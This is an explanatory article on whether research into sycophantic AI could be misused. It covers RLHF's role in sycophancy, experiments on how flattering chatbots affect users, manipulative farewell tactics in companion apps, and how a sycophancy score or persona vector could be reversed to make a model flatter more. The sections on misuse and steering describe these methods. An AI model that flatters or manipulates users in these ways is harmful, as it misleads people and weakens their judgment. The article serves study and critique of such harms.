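# The dual-use ethics of research on how sycophantic AI influences users

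## What sycophancy research is and why it might be misused

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users when this is not warranted. Since the early 2020s, researchers have measured how often chatbots do this, tested how it affects users, and developed methods to reduce or increase it. The stated aim is usually to reduce sycophancy, but some of the work could also help people who want chatbots to flatter users more, or more effectively. This raises the question of whether researchers should run and publish such studies, and in what form.

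An experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows the difficulty. Eight hundred people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to treat whatever the user had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", to stay polite and empathic, and never to disclose its instructions. Other participants, picked at random, got a chatbot instructed to take the opposite stance. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a sample conversation in which the sycophantic chatbot approves of a user's decision not to invite a sister to something and praises the user's efforts to communicate. Afterwards the researchers told everyone that they had assigned the chatbot's stance in advance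 and that it was not a real verdict. Stanford's institutional review board (IRB), the ethics committee that approves research on human participants, had approved the plan.

People who talked to the flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, and they also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A team can use this finding to protect users or to meet a target for returning users. In the preprint of the same work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) printed the chatbot's instructions in full, in about a dozen sentences of plain English.

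Keeping such findings quiet would also do harm. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says in Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) that users know chatbots flatter them but do not know that the flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Without the experiment, nobody outside the AI companies could have said this with much confidence.

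### Sycophancy, persuasion and manipulation

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "sycophant" to the Greek for "fig" and "to show", and notes that it has always implied calculated insincerity for personal gain. A chatbot has nothing to gain, so *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) treats AI sycophancy as a by-product of training data and design choices. When applied to AI, the word describes a pattern in what the system writes and implies no motive.

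Early work looked for this pattern in factual claims, where it is easiest to check. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) defined sycophancy as responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones, such as agreeing that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and her co-authors thought this definition missed the most important cases. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", it contradicts the user's stated belief but still flatters them. They call unwarranted affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image *social sycophancy*, to distinguish it from agreement with a factual claim.

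The word "unwarranted" matters because people are often right, and a chatbot should be able to tell them so. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) exempts politeness, warmth, genuine agreement and appropriate empathy, and reserves the label for support that comes at the expense of independent judgment or needed correction. That distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a family quarrel, which has no agreed correct answer. Cheng and colleagues used the verdicts of r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was at fault. Other researchers don't require the support to be unwarranted. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) studies "active affirmation" of users' views, whether or not the views deserve it. Two papers with "sycophantic" in the title may therefore have tested rather different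 things.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion broadly, as any influence on a belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. This includes rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits a weakness or hides its purpose and so bypasses a person's own judgment. Some philosophers add that the manipulator must intend this, which would mean that no chatbot could be manipulative. The paper defines manipulative AI output by how it is likely to work on the reader, regardless of intention.

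By that test, only some sycophancy is manipulation. A chatbot that calls a dull poem lovely may not steer the user toward anything. But when a user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, one model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The reply sounds like a considered opinion but gives no reason to think the deception was acceptable. It substitutes flattery for an argument, and the user has little chance to notice.

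### Why training on approval tends to produce it

Companies turn a raw language model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the company then adjusts the assistant so that the reward model scores its answers highly. If the people comparing answers even slightly prefer ones that agree with them, the reward model learns that preference too.

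Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes the assistant worse. Take a question that carries a false belief. Let *p* be the share of the untrained model's answers that go along with the belief, and β the strength of the training. For light training, their result comes to roughly this:

change in agreement ≈ β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

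The sign depends only on the last bracket, so training raises sycophancy if agreeing gets a higher average reward than correcting. The middle term, *p*(1 − *p*), shows which questions are at risk. It is 0.25 if the model goes along with the false belief half the time, but only about 0.02 if it does so in 2% of its answers, in which case training hardly changes its behavior. Under heavier training, average rewards are no longer a safe guide, because a few agreeable answers with very high rewards can dominate.

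Researchers disagree about how much real raters supply that bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three public collections of human comparisons. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often, but by margins of only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of that preference occurred where agreement was appropriate. On false claims about moral or personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while raters in a five-country project slightly favoured the less validating one. Even a small bias in the right direction is enough for Shapira's mechanism, but the Meta result suggests that who does the rating and what they are asked to judge matter a lot.

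One kind of sycophancy, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, seems to come from the later stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 openly available models at successive stages. It found this behavior largely absent from the raw models and present in every model that had gone through later training.

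### What the research leaves behind

A research artefact is anything a study releases, including findings, prompts, datasets, scoring methods, code and trained models. Which artefacts a study releases depends on its aim.

Studies that measure how often models flatter users produce test questions and a method for scoring the answers, usually a second language model with grading instructions. *ELEPHANT* (2025), for example, scores five behaviours that protect a user's self-image, such as offering emotional validation or accepting the user's framing of a problem. Other researchers can then reuse these materials. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses thousands of ELEPHANT's Reddit posts to compare chatbots' ordinary interfaces with the connections that software developers use. *SWAY* (2026), another measurement paper, warns that publishing a benchmark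 "creates an optimization target", out of concern that developers will train models to hedge or disagree with everything in order to look unsycophantic. A developer could just as easily use a benchmark to train a model to be more sycophantic.

An influence study measures how an AI system's behaviour affects its users' beliefs, trust or conduct, usually by random assignment. It produces effect sizes, the instructions for each version of the chatbot, questionnaires and participant records. Good experimental design makes these more informative for everyone. The study of "active affirmation" gave its chatbots identical instructions on tone and format and varied only how they responded to users' views, so any difference in the results points to those responses as the cause. Scientists need to know that, and so does anyone designing a product around the same behaviour. Cheng and her co-authors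 put their data, code and materials in a public repository and held back only the live conversations. This protects participants' privacy but doesn't affect what a reader might do with the rest.

Another kind of research changes how much a model flatters, and produces methods, code and sometimes altered models. Much of it aims at mitigation, which means reducing sycophancy or its effects, for example by changing a model's training or warning users. But a method that reduces flattery can often be used to increase it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) describes ways to isolate and adjust the internal patterns behind different sycophantic behaviours, and acknowledges in its ethics statement that others could use them to make models "more manipulatively agreeable". *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) reports a steering method that can amplify sycophancy and names this as a dual-use risk. Both teams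 released their methods anyway, arguing that other researchers need them. Of the three kinds of work, this one provides the most direct means of changing a model but the least information about how the change would affect a user.

### Dual use, from weapons to language

The term "dual use" comes from arms and export control. The European Union applies it to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. In the life sciences, the concern widened to include knowledge, because an experiment that explains how a virus spreads may help someone make it spread faster. Neither version fits a chatbot experiment well, because the feared misuse is seldom military and the dangerous item may be a paragraph of instructions.

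*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use in language technology as the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts developed without harmful intent. This definition excludes unintended secondary harms, such as a translation system that reproduces gender bias, and work whose main purpose is harmful from the start. In *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, van Miltenburg (2025) prefers an older, broader definition that covers any unintended consequence that makes people's lives worse.

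The narrow version is useful in practice because researchers can't do much in particular about dual use if it means every bad consequence. One respondent to van Miltenburg's survey made this point with some irritation, saying that one could ask the same question about matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. The useful reply is to ask about *uplift*, which is how much a publication adds to what someone could do without it. Uplift depends on the reader, and the readers people worry about with sycophancy differ a good deal.

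**The propagandist or fraudster** fits Kaffee's definition exactly, as someone who wants to deceive or exploit people with a tool built for another purpose. Flattery could win a target's trust before a request for money or a political message. Propagandists would need more than flattery, though, because they often want to change people's views, and agreeing with people confirms what they already think.

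**A company that wants users to return** doesn't fit Kaffee's definition well. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) argues that users who feel understood are more likely to keep talking, to disclose more and eventually to defer to the system. A firm could read that and make its chatbot more validating to increase revenue, with harm to users as a side effect rather than a goal. It is unclear whether this counts as malicious, because Kaffee's definition has no obvious place for harm that someone foresees and accepts. Publication complicates the case further, because a company that has read the research can no longer say it didn't know about the risk. Such a company can also run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen groups of real users, while a fraudster mostly lacks this source of knowledge.

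**The developer who amplifies sycophancy by accident** falls outside the definition. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively and, according to The Decoder, admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. Well-intentioned training can also increase sycophancy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports more sycophancy in models trained for warmth, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that automated graders told to reward values such as supportiveness and empathy could push a small model towards inappropriate agreement. Developers like these may never have read any sycophancy research, which might have helped them avoid the problem.

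For influence studies, it makes more sense to define dual use more broadly, as the possibility that someone reuses work done for a good purpose for a harmful one. This definition covers both the company and the fraudster, and it doesn't require deciding whether the company is malicious. The accidental developer is still a borderline case. A developer who copies a published method for making a chatbot warmer has reused research with a harmful effect but not for a harmful purpose. A developer who simply relied on users' thumbs-up ratings hasn't reused any research.

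## What experiments on users have found

Supporters and critics of this research rely on the same few experiments, nearly all from 2025 and 2026. Together, the experiments provide good evidence that a chatbot instructed to side with its users changes what those users think, at least right afterwards. The effect of an ordinary chatbot is much less clear, because most of the experiments compared one specially instructed chatbot with another, and the size of the measured effect depends heavily on how the second one behaved.

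### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first put 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and counted how often each one approved of what the user had done or planned to do. Some prompts were ordinary requests for advice. Others mentioned something harmful or dishonest, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The rest were posts from r/AmITheAsshole where voters had ruled against the poster.

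The paper's headline figure is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but its detailed results suggest a larger gap. The chart almost certainly shows differences in percentage points, because on the Reddit posts humans approved in 0% of cases and the models in 51%, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. On requests for advice, humans approved in 39% of cases and the chart shows the models an average of 48 above that, which would put them at about 87%, more than twice the human rate. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported the headline figure as "49 percent more likely", which would put the models at only about 58% on the same requests.

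Other features of the measure may make the models look worse than they are. The human score on the Reddit posts is zero because of how the researchers chose the posts. They also left out every answer that took no clear side, because human checkers could not reliably tell silent approval from neutrality. For the median model, this left only 885 of the 3,027 answers to requests for advice. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues also calculated explicit approval as a share of all answers. By that measure, most models still scored above the human level on requests for advice, but two of the 11, a Qwen model and a small Mistral model, scored below it.

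### What one conversation does

The same team then ran three experiments on 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, people imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a single reply, which either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the voters that it was wrong. The third experiment was the live chat about a real quarrel. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise put things right. The table gives the average difference in ratings between people who got approval and those who got disapproval.

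| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Live chat about a real quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

A full point on a seven-point scale is a large effect for one conversation. The effects are smaller when people discuss their own quarrels, and the effect on willingness to repair shrinks most. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory count, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

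In the live chat, people also rated the approving version of the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

Whether the reply was warm and chatty or flat and machine-like made no detectable difference to people's judgments of the dispute. Telling some participants that a human had written the reply raised their trust but did not change the effect of the approval. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result. Cheng and colleagues found that the approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. The effect did not depend much on age, personality or familiarity with AI, so they conclude that almost anyone could be susceptible.

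The main weakness is the lack of a neutral condition. In the live chat, the researchers told the second chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the one-point gap is the difference between being told you were right and being told you were wrong. The approving chatbot may have raised people's scores, the disapproving one may have lowered them, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval. They also checked that their approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models did, which makes that side of the comparison realistic, but few people ordinarily use a chatbot that condemns them for eight rounds.

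### Three weeks and a neutral chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, led by Lujain Ibrahim, comes closest to filling this gap. It covers five experiments with 3,075 people. GPT-4o tends to flatter users even without instructions to do so, so the team created a neutral chatbot by having GPT-4o write an answer and then using a second pass to remove any validation.

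The team reports its results as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals vary. If *d* is 0.2, which researchers usually call a small effect, the average member of one group scores higher than about 58% of the other group, where 50% would mean no difference.

The first experiment (228 people) found that people look to friends and family much more than to AI for emotional support and reassurance about their strengths. In the second (391 people), the sycophantic chatbot gave users more emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and reassurance (*d* = 0.73) than the neutral one did, but was no better at giving information. In the third (592 people), users imagined discussing the same problem with someone close to them. After a sycophantic chat, they expected feeling understood to take slightly more effort (*d* = 0.18) and felt less need to discuss the problem further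 (*d* = 0.26).

In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where the user might be doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. People generally preferred advice from friends and family to advice from the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (*d* = 0.19). The sycophantic group was also a little less satisfied with its real-world social life (5.51 against 5.70, *d* = 0.20), although the researchers had labelled this measure exploratory in advance.

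Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others, felt about as well understood by them, showed no loss of intellectual humility, and did not rate themselves more highly against the average person. The finding about effort comes from a single conversation, and the shift in where people wanted to get advice appeared early and then held steady, so neither shows the build-up that the paper's title suggests. Of the measures taken after each conversation, only users' sense that the chatbot understood them grew over the three weeks.

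In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested their suspicion that a sycophantic chat about a conflict might leave users thinking worse of the other person. After one conversation, users of the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral chatbot did, and were no worse at seeing that person's side. This does not refute Cheng's finding, since someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more. But it is a reason to suspect that the disapproving chatbot produced a good part of the gap in Cheng's live chat.

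### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version that affirmed their views, another with a version that questioned them, and a third with the unmodified model. A fourth group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5, and the topics were abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

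Participants rated their views before and after the chat, so the researchers could see which way each chatbot moved them. The sycophantic chatbot made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable one made them less extreme and less certain. Both chatbots therefore contributed to the difference between them, which is consistent with the suspicion about Cheng's live chat. Sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic relative to the average person, an effect that Ibrahim's team did not find over three weeks.

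According to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), the standard models in Rathje's experiments had no effect on political attitudes. This result is more relevant to most users than the results for modified chatbots.

In a smaller experiment on milder topics, Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and stronger moderation of social media. Each person talked to one of four versions of the same model: unmodified, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic, or instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement. People changed their rating in about 37% of discussions, with no detectable difference between versions. However, the accuracy-first version left people less confident in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the unmodified model. With only about 50 people per version,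 the experiment could easily have missed effects of the size Ibrahim's team reports.

### Why a rational user would still be misled

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that these effects would occur even in a user with no vanity. The argument uses a number puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960.

The user sees the sequence 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule. The real rule in this version is "all three numbers are even", but a natural first guess is "even numbers going up by two". The user tells the chatbot this guess and asks for another example. A chatbot that goes along with the guess offers 8-10-12, which seems to confirm it but fits both rules. A more useful example would be 2-8-14, which fits the real rule but not the guess.

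A careful reasoner updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by how much better one of them predicted the new evidence. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10 sequences fit the narrow guess, that 1,000 fit the real rule, and that the user starts out thinking the two equally likely. If the narrow guess were true, the chance of seeing 8-10-12 in particular would be 1 in 10. Under the real rule it would be 1 in 1,000. So:

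new odds = old odds × (1/10 ÷ 1/1,000) = 1 × 100 = 100 to 1 for the narrow guess

After one example the user is 99% sure of the wrong rule, and after a second the odds in its favor are 10,000 to 1. The user's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the chatbot drew its example from everything the real rule allows, when it started from the user's guess. A random draw would have contradicted the guess 99% of the time.

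Now take a large group of such users, half of whom start with the narrow guess and half with the real rule. The chatbot gives each user examples that suit that user's own starting point. The first half become 99% sure of the narrow guess, and nearly all the second half become certain of the real rule. Averaged over everyone, belief in the narrow guess is still exactly 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general, provided that users settle on guesses in proportion to how likely each one looks:

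average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

Here *h* is any hypothesis, *d*₀ is the original evidence and *d*₁ is the chatbot's example. Each member grows more confident in their initial guess, but the group as a whole learns nothing. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a separate model in which a perfectly rational user likewise grows more confident in a hunch each time the AI validates it.

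To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play three rounds of the puzzle with GPT-5.1. They varied how the chatbot picked its sequences and asked people each time to rate how sure they were from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To break the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
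| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People using the unmodified chatbot did about as badly as those using one instructed to confirm their guesses. This is the most worrying result in this group of studies, because nobody had told the unmodified model to be sycophantic. Some of the comparisons are weaker than the table suggests. The difference in discovery between people who saw sequences that confirmed their guess and people who saw sequences that broke it could be due to chance, and the striking contrast between the unmodified chatbot and random sequences came from an exploratory analysis. Dropout was uneven too, with 16.1% of people who saw random sequences never giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming ones. The puzzle was also abstract, took about five minutes, and gave people no reason to care about the answer.

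### Decisions and everyday tasks

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the strongest evidence against the more pessimistic reading. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a pool of 30, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger or how much tax a household owes. People first stated which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one that was also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Cheng's experiments lack this comparison with people who decided alone.

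The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it flattered users on average in all 30 tasks. Yet it drew people away from their first leanings. Among people who decided alone, those with opposite first leanings ended up about one standard deviation apart. The chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. It also made answers slightly more accurate where a correct answer existed. When the researchers described the experiment to 249 academic specialists, 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

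The more sycophantic version removed this benefit, leaving the gap about where it was without any chatbot. So sycophancy pulled people towards their initial views, as in the other experiments, but in the ordinary chatbot useful information outweighed it. This may also explain the different result in the number puzzle, where the chatbot had little to offer except examples and gave the wrong ones. In a decision about tax or savings, even a flattering chatbot may mention something the user has overlooked. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or ego is at stake, and a family quarrel is one such case.

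Their data also help to show which part of sycophancy matters. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Three other results point the same way:

- In Rathje's third experiment, one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the chat.
- In the number puzzle, a chatbot with instructions to praise users, but none about which sequences to show, did no worse than the unmodified one. Its users found the rule 11.8% of the time.
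- In Cheng's experiments, a warmer tone left people's judgments of the dispute unchanged.

Sycophantic AI seems to persuade users mainly by presenting evidence selectively and to please them mainly by validating them. It usually does both, but a designer could in principle change one without the other.

The evidence on practical tasks is thin and mixed. Naveed and Fain asked 198 people to draft two emails, get feedback from one of their four chatbots and revise. People with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for those with the unmodified model, but automated grading showed no difference in final quality. Complaining about a wrong pair of headphones may be too easy a task to reveal a difference. Naveed and Fain note that, on a harder, technical task, Bo and colleagues found that sycophantic help could stop novices from correcting their misconceptions.

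### What users prefer

Rathje's team found that people consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they may not recognize their preference as a liking for flattery.

The last of Ibrahim's five experiments is the cleanest test. Each of 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabeled chatbots (one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging) in random order, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to credit it with the most useful advice.

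More flattery does not always please people more. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, users rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. In Naveed and Fain's discussions of policy, neither sycophantic version scored higher than the unmodified model on respect, satisfaction or trust. The accuracy-first version scored lower than the unmodified model on all three, by between 0.5 and 0.8 points out of five.

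These results fit together if ordinary chatbots are already about as agreeable as most people want. Users would then penalise a chatbot that challenges them but gain little from one that flatters them more. Companies would be tempted, for commercial reasons, to leave sycophancy at its current level rather than keep increasing it. It is less clear what people dislike about being challenged. Naveed and Fain changed their chatbots' tone along with their willingness to disagree, so users may have objected to the tone rather than the disagreement.

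### Lasting harm and life outside the studies

The short-term effects are well established. Different teams, using different models and subjects, have found that a chatbot instructed to take the user's side leaves people more confident in their position than one instructed to oppose it. The evidence that people prefer agreeable chatbots to challenging ones is about as strong. Both findings concern what participants, who are usually paid, report at the end of a session. For instance, Cheng's team measured willingness to apologise to a real person but did not check whether participants later apologised.

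Of the experiments here, only Ibrahim's could detect lasting harm, because only it followed people beyond a single session. After three weeks, people's emotional well-being was no better or worse with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral or challenging one. Longer studies exist, but they are not experiments on sycophancy. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. The study adjusted for dropout but did not assign anyone to use the service, so something else in people's lives could have caused both the chatting and the lower well-being. Companionship also involves much more than flattery.

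The choice of participants and topics also limits how far the results apply to ordinary use. Nearly all the participants were American adults recruited through one website, and they discussed subjects the researchers had chosen. For the live chat, Cheng's team turned away 881 of 1,713 recruits, mostly because they had no quarrel similar enough to the examples. The team also kept to fairly minor disputes to limit distress. The experiments therefore did not test the cases that worry the public most, in which chatbots appear to have fed delusions or suicidal thoughts.

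Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. That is true if the effects last and occur in ordinary use, but nobody has yet shown that they do. The small improvement in decisions that Conlon and Schwardmann found would also add up across that many users, so the number of users alone doesn't show whether today's chatbots do more harm than good.

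## The case that the research could help build manipulative systems

The misuse argument does not depend on proof of lasting harm. A company that earns money from long conversations, or a campaign that wants votes next week, may care only about what people do in the next hour, which is what the experiments measure best. Researchers also change one behaviour at a time, test it on hundreds of people, and publish what worked, giving would-be manipulators results they would struggle to get alone.

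Some researchers who study AI persuasion say their own work could help build manipulative systems. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) warns that developers could use its findings to train models "to be more persuasive to specific target groups for harmful purposes". *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) says its findings could "inform more effective manipulation strategies rather than just their detection". *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for making AI arguments more persuasive and accepts that the method could help someone spread misinformation or manipulate opinions.

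These warnings are short, and they mostly don't explain how someone could go from reading a paper to harming a user. A developer could do so in at least four ways: by treating the findings as a design guide, using a score for detecting sycophancy as a training target, learning which kinds of flattery users fail to notice, or winning users' trust by agreeing with them and then using that trust to change their minds.

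### Findings as a design guide

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports the clearest example of an experiment that also serves as product advice, though it did not study sycophancy. It tested how companion apps, which offer AI characters as friends or partners, respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with an app before saying goodbye, 200 times for each of six popular apps. Across five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user talking, with rates from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none.

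The team then tested which tactics worked. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. They received either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange like this and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using the app or speak badly of it.

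| Reply to the user's goodbye | Messages the user then sent | Would stop using the app | Would criticise it to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 45.6 | 35.5 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 73.8 | 67.3 |
| Demands an answer first | 1.46 | 60.2 | 52.0 |
| Protests that it is too soon | 0.98 | 47.9 | 39.2 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 70.0 | 62.1 |

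The hint produced about 16 times as many messages as the plain farewell (the paper's abstract gives 14), and kept people in the chat for 98 seconds instead of 16. It did no detectable harm to the company, whereas the clingy and coercive replies made people want to quit the app, warn others about it and, to a lesser extent, see the company sued. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity but left enjoyment unchanged, so enjoyment does not explain why people stayed. The hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

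This table can help regulators spot these tricks, but product managers can also use it to choose which ones to adopt. De Freitas and colleagues openly offer their list of tactics to product managers who want to "audit or modify their AI messaging", and say that the subtle ones are especially tempting for firms.

The gain was about 80 seconds in a single sitting, though, and the side effects were what people said they would do with an imaginary app. Nobody checked whether users came back the next day. The tactics also came from the apps, so the paper did not give companies new ones. It added a ranking of the tactics, along with their side effects.

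Sycophancy research is a less consistent guide for designers. Some of it does favour validation, which made people keener to return in Cheng's live chat. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that a chatbot more sycophantic than usual was less enjoyable and less useful. When asked before each decision whether they wanted to consult the chatbot, people chose it for the tasks where they later found it helpful, and showed no preference for the tasks where it entrenched their first leaning. This research could help a designer make a blunt chatbot more agreeable, but it would help much less with an ordinary commercial model.

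### Turning a detector into a training target

To train sycophancy out of a model, a developer needs a way to score it. Let *q*(*y*) be the quality of an answer *y*, *s*(*y*) its sycophancy score, and λ the weight the developer gives to sycophancy. The developer can then train the model to produce answers that score highly on:

*q*(*y*) − λ*s*(*y*)

If the minus sign becomes a plus, the same procedure trains the model to flatter. It needs no new data and no new idea.

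Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, bring the same symmetry inside the model. At each layer of its network, a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, called activations. A trait such as sycophancy corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that researchers can find the direction automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. According to Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Chen's pipeline turns the description into contrasting responses and filters them. The difference between the model's activations on sycophantic and non-sycophantic text then gives the vector, *v*. To steer the model, a developer adds a multiple of that vector to its activations, *h*, while it is running:

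*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets both the strength and the direction of the push. Suppose *v* has length 1 and points towards sycophancy, and the activations measure 2 along it. Setting α to −3 moves them to −1, which makes the model less sycophantic, while setting α to +3 moves them to 5, which makes it more so. Neither change requires retraining the model. Researchers also use persona vectors to monitor a model by checking how far its activations lie along the direction, so the same vector can be used to detect the trait and to control it.

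In practice, steering may reduce sycophancy more reliably than it increases it. Kelkar and colleagues tested ready-made vectors for general roles on two openly available models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. Steering towards Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector on Gemma, and 98% as much on Qwen. Steering towards Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator should have increased sycophancy, but did not reliably do so. This is only weakly reassuring, because these vectors were not the sycophancy vector with its sign flipped, and Qwen already took the user's side on 84% of the test questions, which left little room for an increase. When steered more strongly towards Pacifist, the model began repeating the same phrase.

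A score could also be a poor training target if nearly every conversation already gets the highest value. Frantzi and colleagues used a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to label conversations as sycophantic or not, and it labeled 98% of those with an uninstructed GPT-4o as sycophantic. A yes-or-no score that is nearly always "yes" leaves almost no room to reward further sycophancy, so a developer would need a finer scale.

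Steering also requires access to a model's internals, which a fraudster with an ordinary chatbot account doesn't have, and a fraudster could just instruct the chatbot to flatter people. A company that trains its own models is a more serious potential user of a reversed score. But the score only describes the text, and a model that maximised it might flatter users so heavily that they stopped using it. To make a model that flatters effectively, the company would have to combine the score with data on how users respond, and influence studies supply some of that data.

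### Learning what users fail to notice

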